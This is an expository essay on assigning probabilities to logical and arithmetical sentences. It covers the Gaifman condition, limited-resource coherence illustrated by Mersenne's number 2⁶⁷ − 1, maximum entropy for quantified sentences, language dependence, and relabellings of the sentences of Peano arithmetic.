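Under the Gaifman condition, the probabilities of all quantifier-free sentences (those without "for all" or "there is") determine the probabilities of all other sentences. Gaifman and Snir (1982) prove this in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* by adding one layer of quantifiers at a time.

Let "n has P" mean that toss n of a coin lands heads. Suppose the tosses are independent and each lands heads with probability p, where 0 < p < 1. This determines the probability of every finite combination of results. The probability of at least one head in the first n tosses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of "some toss lands heads" is the limit of this as n grows, which is 1. The probability of "every toss lands heads" is the limit of pⁿ, which is 0.

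The sentence "after every toss there is a later one that lands heads" has two quantifiers. For any particular toss, the chance of heads somewhere in the next n tosses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows, so the claim about that toss has probability 1. Any finite number of these claims then have probability 1 together, and the probability of the full sentence is the limit as more claims are included, which is also 1. The agent is therefore certain that heads will come up infinitely often, although it started with probabilities only for finite runs. A third quantifier would require taking another limit.

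In pure arithmetic, calculation settles every quantifier-free sentence, so by the same argument every true sentence must have probability 1 and every false one probability 0.

### What coherence leaves open

Coherence and the Gaifman condition do not select a single prior. For the named numbers and a property P about which the agent knows nothing, both priors from Carnap's discussion meet these requirements. So does a mixture that gives half its weight to "every number has P" and the other half to a fair coin toss for each number.

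| Prior | Numbers 0 to 9 all have P | Every number has P | Every number has P, after ten positives | Next number has P, after ten positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin for each number | 1/1024 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Equal weight on counts | 1/11 | 0 | 0 | 11/12 |
| Half law, half fair coin | 1025/2048 | 1/2 | 1024/1025 | 2049/2050 |

The agents in the three rows have seen the same ten numbers but disagree about almost everything, and coherence does not determine which of them is right. The mixture learns the law quickly because someone gave this law half the weight beforehand. It would be just as coherent to give that half to "every even number has P and no odd number does".

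Evidence does not always erase the effect of an agent's starting probabilities. Gaifman and Snir prove that two agents who rule out the same possibilities will, with probability 1, come to agree as the evidence grows, though nothing in general bounds how long this takes. The theorem does not cover the agents in the table, who rule out different possibilities. The coin-tossing agent gives the law probability 0 and will never revise it, while the agent with the mixture approaches certainty.

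Nor can we get neutrality by insisting that an agent rule out as little as possible. Hutter and colleagues construct a prior that satisfies the Gaifman condition and gives positive probability to every sentence that has a model of the right kind, meaning one where the names suffice. They list all such sentences, pick a suitable model for each, and give the model picked for the i-th sentence a weight of

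$$\frac{1}{i(i+1)}.$$

The weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1. The construction proves that open-minded priors exist, but the prior it produces is a poor candidate for a neutral one. The first sentence on the list gets a probability of at least 1/2, and moving it to third place lowers that minimum to 1/12. The choice of model also matters, because many models satisfy the same sentence but disagree about others. Any claim to neutrality needs a further rule, such as equal weights or maximum entropy.

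### Reasoners who have not found every proof

Coherence still demands logical omniscience, so a reasoner who is unsure about a remote digit of π needs weaker rules.

In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), Ian Hacking replaced what is logically possible with what is possible as far as a person knows. Under his rules, a sentence must have probability 1 if the person knows it is true. If the person knows that two sentences can't both be true, the probability that one of them is true must be the sum of their probabilities.

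If people automatically knew whatever follows from what they know, then someone who knew the axioms of PA would know all its theorems, and logical omniscience would return. Hacking therefore allowed that someone can know A, know that A implies B, and still not know B, because they have never put the two together. A bookmaker who has put them together can take a sure profit from this person. But a bookmaker who has already heard the result of a race can also take a sure profit from a customer, and we do not call the customer irrational for losing that bet.

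Another option is to keep the random draw but add impossible worlds to the models. In an impossible world, A may be true together with its negation, or A and B may be true while "A and B" is false. A reasoner can then give some weight to a world where the result of a wrong calculation is true. Elliott (2017), in *Impossible worlds and partial belief*, points out a problem with this approach. In the ordinary theory, the content of a sentence is the set of worlds where it is true, and combinations of such sets have probabilities. If the impossible worlds are varied enough, the set where A and B are both true is no longer the set where "A and B" is true, and no other sentence is true in exactly that set. In this theory, the reasoner then has at least as many opinions that no sentence can express as opinions that some sentence can. Restricting the impossible worlds would avoid this, but Elliott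 argues that it would again make the reasoner infallible to a strong degree.

### Coherence within a finite stock

Gaifman returned to the subject in 2004 in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*, where he limited the sentences that receive probabilities instead of adding worlds. A reasoner considers a finite set of sentences and assigns probabilities only to those. The probabilities have to be consistent only with proofs whose every line is in the set.

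An agent that assigns a probability to every sentence cannot avoid omniscience by ignoring long proofs, because long proofs consist of short steps. Suppose the agent respects only single steps of reasoning, so that whenever some sentences have probability 1, anything that follows from them in one step does too. The axioms have probability 1, so every later line of a proof does as well, including the theorem at the end. Assigning probabilities to only a finite stock of sentences avoids this, because a proof does not constrain the agent if it passes through a sentence outside the stock.

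Gaifman's example is Marin Mersenne's belief that the number N = 2⁶⁷ − 1, or 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, is prime. Mersenne, a French friar and mathematician, published a list in 1644 of the exponents n up to 257 for which he said 2ⁿ − 1 is prime, and he included 67. He had no practical way to test a number of this size, and he was wrong. Édouard Lucas proved in 1876 that N is not prime, without finding its factors. Frank Nelson Cole found them, which he later said had taken "three years of Sundays", and presented them at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in 1903. Without speaking, he worked out N on one side of the blackboard, multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on the other, and got the same number.

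By the ordinary rules, Mersenne's opinion was incoherent from the start. PA refutes "N is prime" with little more than one multiplication, so the only permitted probability was 0. Gaifman's rule is more reasonable. Mersenne's stock would have contained "N is prime", its negation and some results about smaller numbers, but not the sentence "193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = N". Every refutation available to us uses lines that he had never considered, so he could give "N is prime" a probability of 0.9 without breaking any rule that applied to him. A member of Cole's audience who followed the multiplication had all its lines in stock and had to give "N is prime" a probability of 0.

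Between Lucas's proof and Cole's factorization, someone who had worked through the proof had to be certain that N was composite but could be very unsure of its factors. Any prime factor of N must be one more than a multiple of 134, and about 90 million such numbers lie below the square root of N. Cole's smaller factor, 193,707,721, is the 1,445,580th of them. A reasoner in 1890 could give "193,707,721 divides N" a tiny probability, although PA proves it.

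### What the finite stock does not supply

Gaifman's proposal does well on computability, because we can always work out what a stock proves. We mark the axioms it contains, then mark every sentence in it that follows in one step from marked ones, and repeat until a round adds nothing. Each round but the last marks at least one new sentence, so a stock of a thousand sentences needs at most about a thousand rounds. For PA as a whole, no procedure can decide for every sentence whether it is provable.

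But the rules still barely constrain the choice of numbers. If Mersenne's stock contains no proof that bears on N, any probability for "N is prime" is allowed, as long as its negation gets the rest. A reasoner who is indifferent between the two sentences would say 1/2. By the prime number theorem, about one number in 46 near N is prime, so a reasoner who treats N as a typical number of its size would say 1/46, or 1/23 on noticing that N is odd. Mersenne himself was evidently much more confident that N is prime. The number theory behind the two lower values has to come from outside the finite stock.

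If the reasoner assigns equal probabilities, the answer depends on the stock of sentences. When "N is not prime" is replaced with two sentences, "N has exactly two prime factors" and "N has more than two", the probability of "N is prime" drops from 1/2 to 1/3. The reasoner has only divided the alternatives more finely, without calculating or learning anything about N. Keynes's objection to indifference therefore applies here too. Gaifman accepted that a person's probabilities shift with the context in which they are reasoning, which makes a shift between stocks less objectionable in itself, but doesn't justify its direction or size.

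Growth of the stock raises a further difficulty. Suppose that A implies B, but only by way of an intermediate sentence C that the agent has never considered. The agent may then give A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.2. When C enters the stock, along with proofs that A implies C and that C implies B, the numbers must satisfy

$$P(A) \le P(C) \le P(B),$$

and 0.9 and 0.2 do not. The usual Bayesian method of revision is to condition on what one has learned, but conditioning needs a prior probability for the new information, and the old stock assigned none to C or to the steps leading through it. The rules require only that A end up no more probable than B. The agent may lower A to 0.2, raise B to 0.9 or move both to 0.5.

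## Maximum entropy for sentences with quantifiers, 1989 to the 2020s

In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed maximum entropy as a general rule for reasoning from partial information. It is clear how to apply the rule to a finite list of possibilities, but less clear what to maximise when sentences contain "for all" and "there is" and the number of objects is unknown or infinite. The random-worlds method counts the N-object worlds that fit the agent's knowledge and lets N grow. In some languages this leads to maximum entropy, even though the method does not assume it.

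### Why counting worlds maximises entropy

Suppose an agent knows only that at most 30 per cent of objects have the property P. With ten objects, zero, one, two or three of them can have P, so 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 worlds fit what the agent knows. Exactly three objects have P in 120 of them. With a hundred objects, between 25 and 30 have P in 99.8 per cent of the worlds that fit. Most of these worlds are close to the limit because there are far more ways to choose 30 objects out of a hundred than to choose 20.

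In general, the number of worlds in which r of the N objects have P is

$$\binom{N}{r} = \frac{N!}{r!\,(N-r)!} \approx 2^{N H(r/N)},$$

where H(u) is the entropy in bits of a distribution with probabilities u and 1 − u. The approximation comes from replacing each factorial m! by (m/e)ᵐ, which is accurate enough here because the error grows only like a power of N. H(0.3) is about 0.88 and H(0.2) about 0.72. The difference looks small, but N multiplies it in the exponent. With a thousand objects, there are nearly 10⁴⁸ times as many worlds with 300 positives as with 200.

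If the agent knows nothing else about a named object c, the probability that c has P is the average share of objects with P in the worlds that fit. This is 0.26 for ten objects, 0.29 for a hundred and 0.3 in the limit. Maximum entropy gives 0.3 directly, because 0.3 is the closest to 1/2 of the shares from 0 to 0.3.

With k one-place predicates, objects can have 2ᵏ combinations of properties, and each object has exactly one. Grove, Halpern and Koller (1994), in *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy*, showed that knowledge expressed in such a language does little more than restrict the share of objects with each combination, even if it contains quantifiers. They then proved that worlds whose shares lie near the entropy maximum far outnumber the others as the number of objects, N, grows. Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská had published a similar result in 1989 for a narrower language that could state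 simple proportions but not name individuals.

The method treats properties as independent unless something the agent knows connects them. If the agent in the hepatitis example also knows that 25 per cent of all patients have blue eyes, the method assigns probability 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 to Eric having both hepatitis and blue eyes.

Quantifiers cause some trouble even here, because the shares at the entropy maximum don't always settle the probability of a quantified sentence. "Nothing has P" and "about 0 per cent of objects have P" lead to the same maximum, a share of 0. But "something has P" has probability 0 given the first and 1 given the second, because only one arrangement leaves P empty and a great many put a few objects in it. There can also be two maxima. If the agent knows that either at most 30 or at least 70 per cent of objects have P, the probability that c has P can be 0.3, 0.5 or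 0.7, depending on the leeway allowed around each percentage.

### Relations between objects

The proof needs a finite list of kinds of object. No such list exists once the language contains a relation such as "x admires y", because an object may admire exactly one other, exactly two, and so on. In almost every large world, no two objects have exactly the same properties expressible in the language, so counting the objects of each kind no longer summarises the world. Grove and colleagues conjecture that maximum entropy has no useful connection with random worlds in this case, and remark that it isn't even clear how to state the theorem.

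Their companion paper, *Asymptotic conditional probabilities*, shows that if the agent's knowledge may involve a two-place relation, no program can always determine whether a sentence has a limiting probability. This holds even without statistical information, and for sentences with quantifiers nested only two deep.

A sentence about relations can require a world with N objects to contain a record of the first N steps of some program. Given that sentence, the probability of "the program has stopped" has limit 1 if the program eventually stops and limit 0 if it runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops, so no program can compute all these limits. The limits in the zero-one law were computable because they did not depend on whether a program stops.

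For structures closer to arithmetic, problems arise even without conditions. Compton, Henson and Shelah, in *Nonconvergence, undecidability, and intractability in asymptotic problems*, considered random relations on objects in a fixed order, and random functions of two arguments. These settings share features with arithmetic, where numbers have an order and addition and multiplication are functions of two arguments. In both settings, some sentences have no limiting probability, and no program can pick out the sentences whose limit is at most a given fraction, such as 1/2. More restricted settings behave better. *Asymptotic Expressivity of Inference Frameworks* (2024) shows how to approximate the probabilities of queries in certain probabilistic networks without reference to the number of objects.

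### Two definitions for infinitely many objects

No finite world satisfies PA, so a prior for arithmetic must cover an infinite domain, whose objects we can name t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on. The philosopher Jon Williamson compares two ways of extending Jaynes's principle to such domains in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?* (2023).

The entropy limit, which Barnett and Paris proposed in 2008, uses finite domains. We read "everything" as "all of t₁ to tₙ" and "something" as "at least one of t₁ to tₙ", find the distribution of greatest entropy that satisfies the premises under this reading, and let n grow.

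Williamson's own definition starts with probability functions on the whole infinite language that are coherent and satisfy the Gaifman condition. For each n, a function P gives a distribution over the possible worlds of the first n objects, and the entropy of that distribution is the n-entropy Hₙ(P). P has greater entropy than Q if Hₙ(P) > Hₙ(Q) for all sufficiently large n. A maximal entropy function satisfies the premises, and no other function that satisfies them has greater entropy.

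Take as the only premise that "everything has P" has probability 0.7. On n objects, entropy is greatest if the world where all n have P gets 0.7 and the other 2ⁿ − 1 worlds share the remaining 0.3 equally. As n grows, this approaches a mixture with weight 0.7 on the law and weight 0.3 on a separate fair coin for each object. The probability that t₁ has P is therefore

$$0.7 + \frac{0.3}{2} = 0.85,$$

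and both definitions give this answer. With 0.5 in place of 0.7, it is the mixture of half law and half fair coin that was so quick to learn a law from ten positive instances. So maximum entropy can lead to a prior that learns laws, but in this case only because the premise gave the law a positive probability to begin with.

Williamson conjectured in 2017 that the definitions agree whenever the entropy limit exists and satisfies the premises. Researchers have confirmed this for premises that the agent accepts with certainty, if the premises use only one-place predicates or if their quantifiers all stand at the front and are all "there is" or all "for all". The conjecture also holds for a single premise of the form "A has probability c" if it holds for both A and its negation. The general question was open in 2023. The entropy limit can fail to exist when a premise mixes the two quantifiers.

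### A premise with no maximal function

Both definitions fail for the sentence "Some x is related to every y." On n objects, almost every world that satisfies it contains just one such x, which is equally likely to be any of the n objects. The chance that this x is among the first ten is about 10/n, which tends to 0 as n grows. Under the entropy limit, the relations among the first ten objects, or any other fixed number, therefore behave like fair coin tosses. This probability function gives the sentence itself probability 0.

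The problem for maximal entropy functions is that some other function always has higher entropy. Suppose t₁ is certain to be related to everything and a fair coin settles every other pair. Of the n² pairs among the first n objects, n are then fixed, so the n-entropy is n² − n bits. Tossing a coin first to decide whether t₁ or t₂ has this role adds almost one bit when n is large. Choosing evenly among four objects adds almost two bits, and choosing among 1,024 adds almost ten. There is no best choice, because probability cannot be spread evenly over infinitely many objects.

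Landes, Rafiee Rad and Williamson (2022), in *Determining Maximal Entropy Functions for Objective Bayesian Inductive Logic*, prove that no probability function satisfying the premise has maximal entropy. Given any P that satisfies the premise, they construct P′ by tossing fair coins to decide which objects t₁ is related to, then giving t₂ the relations that t₁ had under P, t₃ those that t₂ had, and so on. P′ still satisfies the premise. Its n-entropy is at least as high as that of P, since the new coins contribute n bits and the relations they displace from the first n objects contributed at most n. The two functions differ because the first object with any chance of being related to everything comes one place later under P′. An even mixture of two different distributions has more entropy than the average of their entropies, so the mixture of P and P′ has higher n-entropy than P for all large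 n, which means P is not maximal.

The same happens with longer alternations of "there is" and "for all". Landes and colleagues suggest comparing functions under every renumbering of the objects that the premises do not name. Moving the special object down the list then no longer counts as a gain, but spreading its role over more objects still does. They fall back on a pragmatic policy of using any function with "sufficiently great" entropy. For instance, one might give each object the same small probability s of being related to everything, independently of the others. The probability that the first hundred objects include such an object is then 63 per cent if s is 0.01, and 10 per cent if s is 0.001. Nothing in the premise favours either value, and leaving that choice open seems a large concession for a principle that is supposed to remove arbitrary choices.

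### No premises, and the axioms of arithmetic

With no premises, there is exactly one maximal entropy function. It extends equal weights on worlds to infinitely many objects, so each basic sentence has probability 1/2 independently of the rest, and "everything has P" has probability 0. The zero-one law still holds, and examining some objects still gives no information about the others.

Landes and colleagues show that if this function gives a premise positive probability, maximising entropy subject to the premise gives the same result as conditioning the function on it. This is reassuring because most Bayesians regard conditioning as the right response to new information, but it also has odd consequences. Suppose the agent learns that either t₁ has P or some x is related to every y. The agent had given the second alternative probability 0, so it becomes certain that t₁ has P. It would reach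 the same conclusion if the second alternative were "everything has Q". A mathematician who learned that either a remote digit of π is even or a certain general law holds would not conclude that the digit is even.

In such cases, Williamson reports, a program can decide which conclusions follow from a large class of premises, because one can replace each quantified sentence with a quantifier-free one. But this works because those premises give every sentence that names no object a probability of 0 or 1, which leaves the agent no uncertainty about general matters and little to compute.

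Many axioms of arithmetic are universal statements, such as "0 is not the next number after any number" and "x + 0 = x for every x". The function for no premises gives these axioms probability 0, and conditioning can never raise that. Maximum entropy has an advantage here, because it can sometimes start from a premise that had probability 0. For example, it can take "everything has P" as a certain premise without difficulty. Arithmetic as a whole is less straightforward. Williamson's languages have no function symbols and no equality sign, so we have to express "next number", addition, multiplication and equality as relations, with axioms to govern them. The result then depends on what the agent knows about the names.

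If t₁, t₂, t₃, … stand for 0, 1, 2, … and the premises include the addition and multiplication tables, then the Gaifman condition again forces true sentences of arithmetic to have probability 1 and false ones to have probability 0. Only one probability function satisfies the premises, so maximizing entropy has no effect on the result.

If different names stand for different numbers but the premises don't settle which name goes with which number, there is no maximal function. Exactly one name stands for 0, so any function P that satisfies the premises gives "t₁ is 0", "t₂ is 0" and so on probabilities that add up to 1. Infinitely many equal numbers cannot add up to 1, so two names must have different probabilities of standing for 0. Swapping these two names throughout P gives another function that satisfies the premises and, once n covers both names, has the same n-entropy as P. An even mixture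 of the two functions has greater entropy than either, so P is not maximal.

So an agent that wants betting odds on a remote digit of π gets either the answer, which it cannot compute in time, or no recommendation.

### Learning by calibration

Williamson replies to the charge that maximum entropy cannot learn. In the version of objective Bayesianism he defends, probabilities should obey the usual laws, match known frequencies and otherwise be as even as possible. The agent learns from evidence through statistics, by matching its probabilities to frequencies, and only then applies maximum entropy. Carnap had instead tried to build learning into the prior.

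Suppose a statistician computes a confidence interval from a sample, using a procedure that captures the true frequency in, say, 95 per cent of its uses. If the interval for P runs from 0.7 to 0.8, the agent adds a premise for each unexamined object, giving it a probability in that range of having P. Maximizing entropy then gives 0.7, the value nearest to 1/2. Conditioning the coin-flip function on the sample would have left the probability at 1/2, but on this view that doesn't matter, because the agent was never supposed to learn that way. Williamson also sees an advantage over Carnap, whose priors always treat the objects as interchangeable, because a statistician can make that assumption only where it suits the data.

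Minimizing worst-case expected loss also favors picking 0.7. Suppose an agent that gives an event probability p loses −log₂ p bits if the event happens. If the true frequency may lie anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8, an agent that says 0.7 has an expected loss of at most 0.881 bits. One that says 0.75 has an expected loss of 0.891 bits if the frequency is 0.7. Williamson proves that the maximal entropy function has the smallest worst-case expected loss when the premises amount to constraints on finitely many quantifier-free sentences. In 2023 he did not know how far the result extends beyond such premises.

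Calibration improves the probabilities for the digits of π. Of the first thousand decimals, 95 are 7s, which gives a 95 per cent interval from about 0.077 to 0.113. If the language distinguishes only "7" from "not 7", maximum entropy puts the probability that a remote digit is 7 at 0.113, the value in the interval closest to 1/2. This is much better than 1/2, but nothing about π justifies choosing the top of the interval.

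The procedure assumes that the first thousand decimals are a fair sample of the much later ones. The corresponding assumption fails badly for primes. Of the numbers from 1 to 1,000, 168 are prime, or about one in six, but near Mersenne's number 2⁶⁷ − 1 only about one in 46 is. Testing randomly chosen numbers of the right size would work well, but an agent would need some reason to think that size matters, and the frequency of primes among small numbers doesn't provide one.

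General laws are the harder case. Suppose an agent has checked a thousand numbers and all of them have P. A 95 per cent interval for the frequency of P then runs from about 0.997 to 1, and maximum entropy gives each unchecked number an independent probability of 0.997. The probability that the next thousand numbers all have P is

$$0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05,$$

while Carnap's equal weights on counts would make it about 1/2. The probability that every number has P is still 0. Calibration has taught the agent what to expect of the next number and nothing about the law.

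The agent could add a premise about the law directly, as in the example where "everything has P" had probability 0.7. It could perhaps take the figure from the track record of similar conjectures, though it would first have to decide which conjectures are similar. But if the agent keeps the 0.7 premise, adds the premise that t₁ has P and maximises entropy again, the law stays at 0.7 even with this further positive instance. Conditioning would have raised it to 0.7/0.85, or about 0.82. To become more confident, the agent has to replace the 0.7 with a higher number, which maximum entropy doesn't determine.

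## How the answer changes with the chosen language

To maximise entropy over possible worlds, an agent needs a list of those worlds, and the list depends on the words in its language. Suppose we have no evidence about a ball's colour. If "red" is our only colour word, there are two worlds, red and not red, and "the ball is red" has probability 1/2. If we also have the words "blue" and "green", and know that the ball has at most one of the three colours, there are four worlds (red, blue, green and none of these), and the same sentence has probability 1/4.

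Equal weights have the greatest entropy in both languages, so these are also the maximum entropy answers. The second language has a few more words, but we learned nothing new about the ball between the two answers.

Halpern and Koller (2004) show in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* that the answer can depend on the language even when we know some of the probabilities. Suppose we know that a bird flies with probability 1/2. A language with the words "bird" and "flies" has four possible worlds. Giving them equal weights fits what we know, and "this is a bird" then has probability 1/2. A language with the words "bird" and "flying bird" has only three worlds, because every flying bird is a bird. Equal weights still fit what we know, but "this is a bird" now has probability 2/3.

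### Adding words and splitting categories

Not every change of language has this effect. If we add the word "heavy" to the language that has only "red", there are four worlds, and the ball is red in two of them, so the probability of red stays at 1/2. Adding "heavy" also leaves the colour probabilities unchanged when the agent has constraints on the colour. The entropy of colour and weight together is the entropy of the colour plus the average entropy of the weight once the colour is known. That average is at most 1 bit, and it reaches 1 bit if "heavy" has probability 1/2 whatever the colour. The colour distribution that maximised entropy before therefore still does.

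Maximum entropy has an advantage over some rivals because adding unused words to the language doesn't change its answer. *Maximum Entropy and Inductive Logic II* (Landes, 2015) contrasts it with the centre-of-mass method, which averages all the distributions that fit the agent's knowledge. Suppose the agent knows only that red has a probability of at least 1/2. If "red" is the only word, the average over the range from 1/2 to 1 is 3/4. If we add "heavy" and average over all the distributions on four worlds that give red at least 1/2, the answer falls to 11/16. Maximum entropy gives 1/2 both times. *Invariant Equivocation* (2016) nevertheless leans towards the centre of mass, because it gives a value inside the permitted range, while maximum entropy often gives one at the edge. For the digits of π, the centre of mass would be the middle of the confidence interval instead of the top, but this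 answer can change with every unused word.

Adding words to the language leaves the old maximum entropy probabilities unchanged when every old world splits into the same number of new ones. Adding "heavy" splits both "red" and "not red" in two, so the probability of red stays at 1/2. Adding "blue" and "green" instead splits "not red" into three worlds (blue, green and neither) and leaves "red" whole, so the probability of red falls to 1/4. If we then divide red into crimson, scarlet and maroon, three of the six worlds are red and the probability is 1/2 again.

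### What an invariant method can conclude

Halpern and Koller, who had also worked on the random-worlds method, asked whether any other method could do better. To answer this, they had to define what it means to ask the same question in a different language. An event is a set of a language's worlds, and a change of representation translates every event in the old language into an event in the new one. The translation must preserve "not" and "or", and it must be faithful, which means that one event implies another exactly when the first event's translation implies the second's. Translating "not red" as "blue, green or none of these" is faithful. Translating both "red" and "heavy" as "round" is not, because it would add the information that the ball is red exactly when it is heavy.

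In their framework, an inference method starts with all the distributions that fit the agent's knowledge and keeps some of them. The agent accepts whatever is true of all the distributions kept. Deduction keeps every distribution, and maximum entropy keeps those with the greatest entropy. A method is representation independent if faithfully translating both the knowledge and the conclusion never affects whether the agent may draw the conclusion.

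Halpern and Koller prove that when an agent's knowledge consists only of things it is certain of, such a method adds almost nothing to deduction. If the agent's knowledge neither implies nor excludes an event, the agent can conclude only that the event's probability is strictly between 0 and 1.

The reason is easiest to see for an agent that knows nothing. Suppose a method gives "red" a probability above 1/10 for this agent. Now take a language with ten colours, where the ball must have exactly one of them. For each colour, a faithful translation turns "red" into that colour and "not red" into the other nine. The method must therefore give all ten colours a probability above 1/10, and the total exceeds 1. With enough colours, the same argument rules out any lower bound above 0, and applying it to "not red" rules out any upper bound below 1.

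The theorem does not cover probabilistic knowledge. The paper's 1995 conference version claimed a stronger result that did, but Jaeger showed in 1996 that the claim was wrong. One counterexample is a method that concludes a probability is at least 1/3 when the agent knows only that it is at least 1/4, and otherwise uses only deduction. This method is representation independent and goes beyond deduction, though it has no obvious use.

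Most useful methods treat unrelated sentences as independent until there is a reason not to, and Halpern and Koller prove that no such method is representation independent. Suppose an agent knows only that a coin lands heads with probability 1/2, and let q be an unrelated sentence. If the two are independent, then "the coin lands heads exactly when q is true" has probability 1/2, however probable q is. Now take a language that divides heads into three cases, H₁, H₂ and H₃, and tails into T₁, T₂ and T₃. One faithful translation turns the sentence into "H₁ or T₁", another into "H₂ or T₂", and a third into "H₃ or T₃". None of them changes what the agent knows about heads. A representation-independent method would therefore have to give each of these three sentences probability 1/2, which is impossible because they are mutually exclusive and their probabilities would total 3/2.

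The hope for such a method was old. The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed the requirement of linguistic invariance in 1961 to defend a particular rule of induction. Stephen Barker pointed out in a published comment that Salmon's rule did not meet the requirement.

Halpern and Koller conclude that we should require answers to stay the same under only some translations between languages. Refining "colourful" into "red, blue or green" seems reasonable, but turning "red" into "sparrow" does not. Some faithful translations look doubtful even when they keep to the subject. One of their examples replaces "x has Q" with "x has Q, and so do c₁ to c₁₀₀". This is faithful, because all hundred names might stand for the same object. But learning that c₁ to c₁₀₀ all have Q along with x could well call for different expectations about another object than learning only that x has Q.

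Their alternative is for the agent to decide which translations count as reasonable and to choose priors for the different languages that agree under those translations. If it then updates by relative entropy, moving to the nearest distributions that fit the new information, the updated distributions also agree. The agent may also use a set of priors instead of one, such as every prior that makes colour and weight independent. It can then divide the colours as finely as it likes without affecting its conclusions, but it no longer has any opinion about how probable red is.

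### Relabelling the sentences of arithmetic

For arithmetic, we can use the axioms to choose which translations to allow, namely those that preserve all logical relations. If we count two sentences of PA as the same when PA proves them equivalent, the sentences form a countable Boolean algebra, a system in which "and", "or" and "not" obey their usual laws.

This algebra has no smallest elements above the refutable sentences. If PA does not refute A, then PA with A as an extra axiom is consistent. By Rosser's stronger form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some sentence B is independent of this larger theory. "A and B" is then strictly stronger than A, and PA does not refute it. Saitou and Noguchi's *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) reports a computer-checked proof of the theorem for every consistent theory that contains a modest amount of induction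 and whose axioms a program can list.

Keynes tried to save the principle of indifference by applying it only to alternatives that do not split into smaller ones of the same form. PA undermines this approach because any alternative that a single sentence can express splits again. The only alternatives that never split are the complete theories that contain PA, and there are uncountably many of them, so they cannot all have the same positive probability.

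A relabelling replaces each sentence with a sentence, preserving "and", "or", "not" and provability. Up to provable equivalence, every sentence is the replacement of exactly one sentence. For any two independent sentences A and B, some relabelling replaces A with B. To build it, we match the sentences that imply A with those that imply B, alternating between the two lists as in the proof of the zero-one law. Whenever a new sentence cuts some of the pieces made so far on one side, we cut the corresponding pieces on the other side in the same way. We can always do this because every piece can be divided further. We then do the same for ¬A and ¬B. Any sentence C is equivalent to "(A and C) or (¬A and C)", so relabelling the two halves separately relabels C.

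Now suppose that a coherent probability P is neutral in the sense that no relabelling changes the probability of any sentence. All independent sentences then have the same probability, p. Take an independent sentence A and a sentence B that is independent of PA together with A. "A and B" and "A and not B" are both independent of PA, they exclude each other, and one of them holds exactly when A does. Therefore

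$$p = P(A) = P(A \wedge B) + P(A \wedge \neg B) = 2p,$$

which gives p = 0. But ¬A is independent too, so p = 1 − p, which gives p = 1/2. No number meets both conditions, so no such P exists.

The earlier contradiction, in which the probabilities of three mutually exclusive sentences added up to 3/2, ruled out giving every independent sentence probability 1/2. This proof rules out every other shared value. A coherent prior must therefore make some independent sentences more probable than others with the same logical role. The difference may depend on the choice of basic sentences or, in some later proposals, on sentence length.

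### Two sets of basic sentences

If we treat sentences of arithmetic as the same when PA proves them equivalent, they form a countable Boolean algebra with no smallest nonzero elements. Any such algebra has a list of basic sentences A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, where every combination of truth values is consistent with PA and every sentence of arithmetic is provably equivalent to a combination of finitely many of them. Tossing a fair coin for each basic sentence gives a coherent prior that has the greatest possible entropy on every initial stretch of the list and assigns A₁ probability 1/2.

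We can make a second list from the first. Let B₁ be "A₁ or A₂", and let B₂ be "A₁ or (A₃ and not A₂)". B₁ and B₂ divide the possibilities into four cases.

| Case | B₁ | B₂ | Probability with the A's as basic | Probability with the B's as basic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | true | true | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| A₂ but not A₁ | true | false | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A₃ but neither A₁ nor A₂ | false | true | 1/8 | 1/4 |
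| None of A₁, A₂, A₃ | false | false | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Let B₃ have the same truth value as A₂ in the first case, A₃ in the second and A₄ in the last two. B₄ matches the next A in each case, and so on. Every combination of the B's is consistent with PA, and every sentence is equivalent to a combination of finitely many of them, so the B's can serve as basic sentences just as well as the A's. But A₁ is now "B₁ and B₂", so its probability is 1/4.

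If the B's look contrived, it is only because we defined them from the A's. Someone who started with the B's would find the A's just as odd, since they would define A₂ as "B₁, and if B₂ then B₃".

Another problem is that no program can produce such a list for PA. If one could, we could decide whether any sentence S has a proof. We would search for a proof that S is equivalent to some combination of basic sentences, and the search would always succeed. A program could then check whether that combination is true on every line of its truth table, which is the case exactly when S is a theorem. This would contradict Church's theorem.

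A program can produce a list of sentences that combine freely, as long as the list doesn't have to express every sentence of arithmetic. *Pour-El's Landscape* (2023) describes a mechanical way to find an independent sentence for any consistent extension of a very weak arithmetic called R, provided a program can list the extension's axioms. Repeating this generates as many freely combining sentences as we like. But some sentences of arithmetic will not be equivalent to any combination of them, and deciding the listed sentences by coin toss doesn't determine the probabilities of those others.

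### Relabellings that a program can carry out

A program can carry out the relabellings in the proof, so an agent could use them. Pour-El and Kripke (1967), in *Deduction-preserving "Recursive Isomorphisms" between theories*, showed that a program can carry out a relabelling between the sentences of PA and those of any theory that meets certain conditions. *There are no minimal essentially undecidable Theories* (2022) states these conditions. The theory must be consistent, a program must be able to list its theorems, and it must be possible to translate R into it. R does little more than give the sums and products of particular numbers and list the numbers below a given one.

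*Essential Hereditary Undecidability* (2022) gives a more general form that covers any two effectively inseparable theories. In such a theory, a program can take any mechanical attempt to separate the theorems from the refutable sentences and find a sentence that the attempt fails to sort. Given the two theories and these programs, one can also construct the relabelling mechanically.

Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the usual foundation for mathematics, meets the conditions if it is consistent. A program can therefore turn every sentence of arithmetic into a sentence of set theory so that theorems of PA, and only those, become theorems of ZF. The program need not preserve meaning, so a claim about prime numbers may become a claim about infinite sets. Any coherent prior for set theory gives a coherent prior for arithmetic if we assign each arithmetic sentence the probability of its counterpart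 in set theory. A principle based only on logical relations must therefore treat the two subjects the same way.

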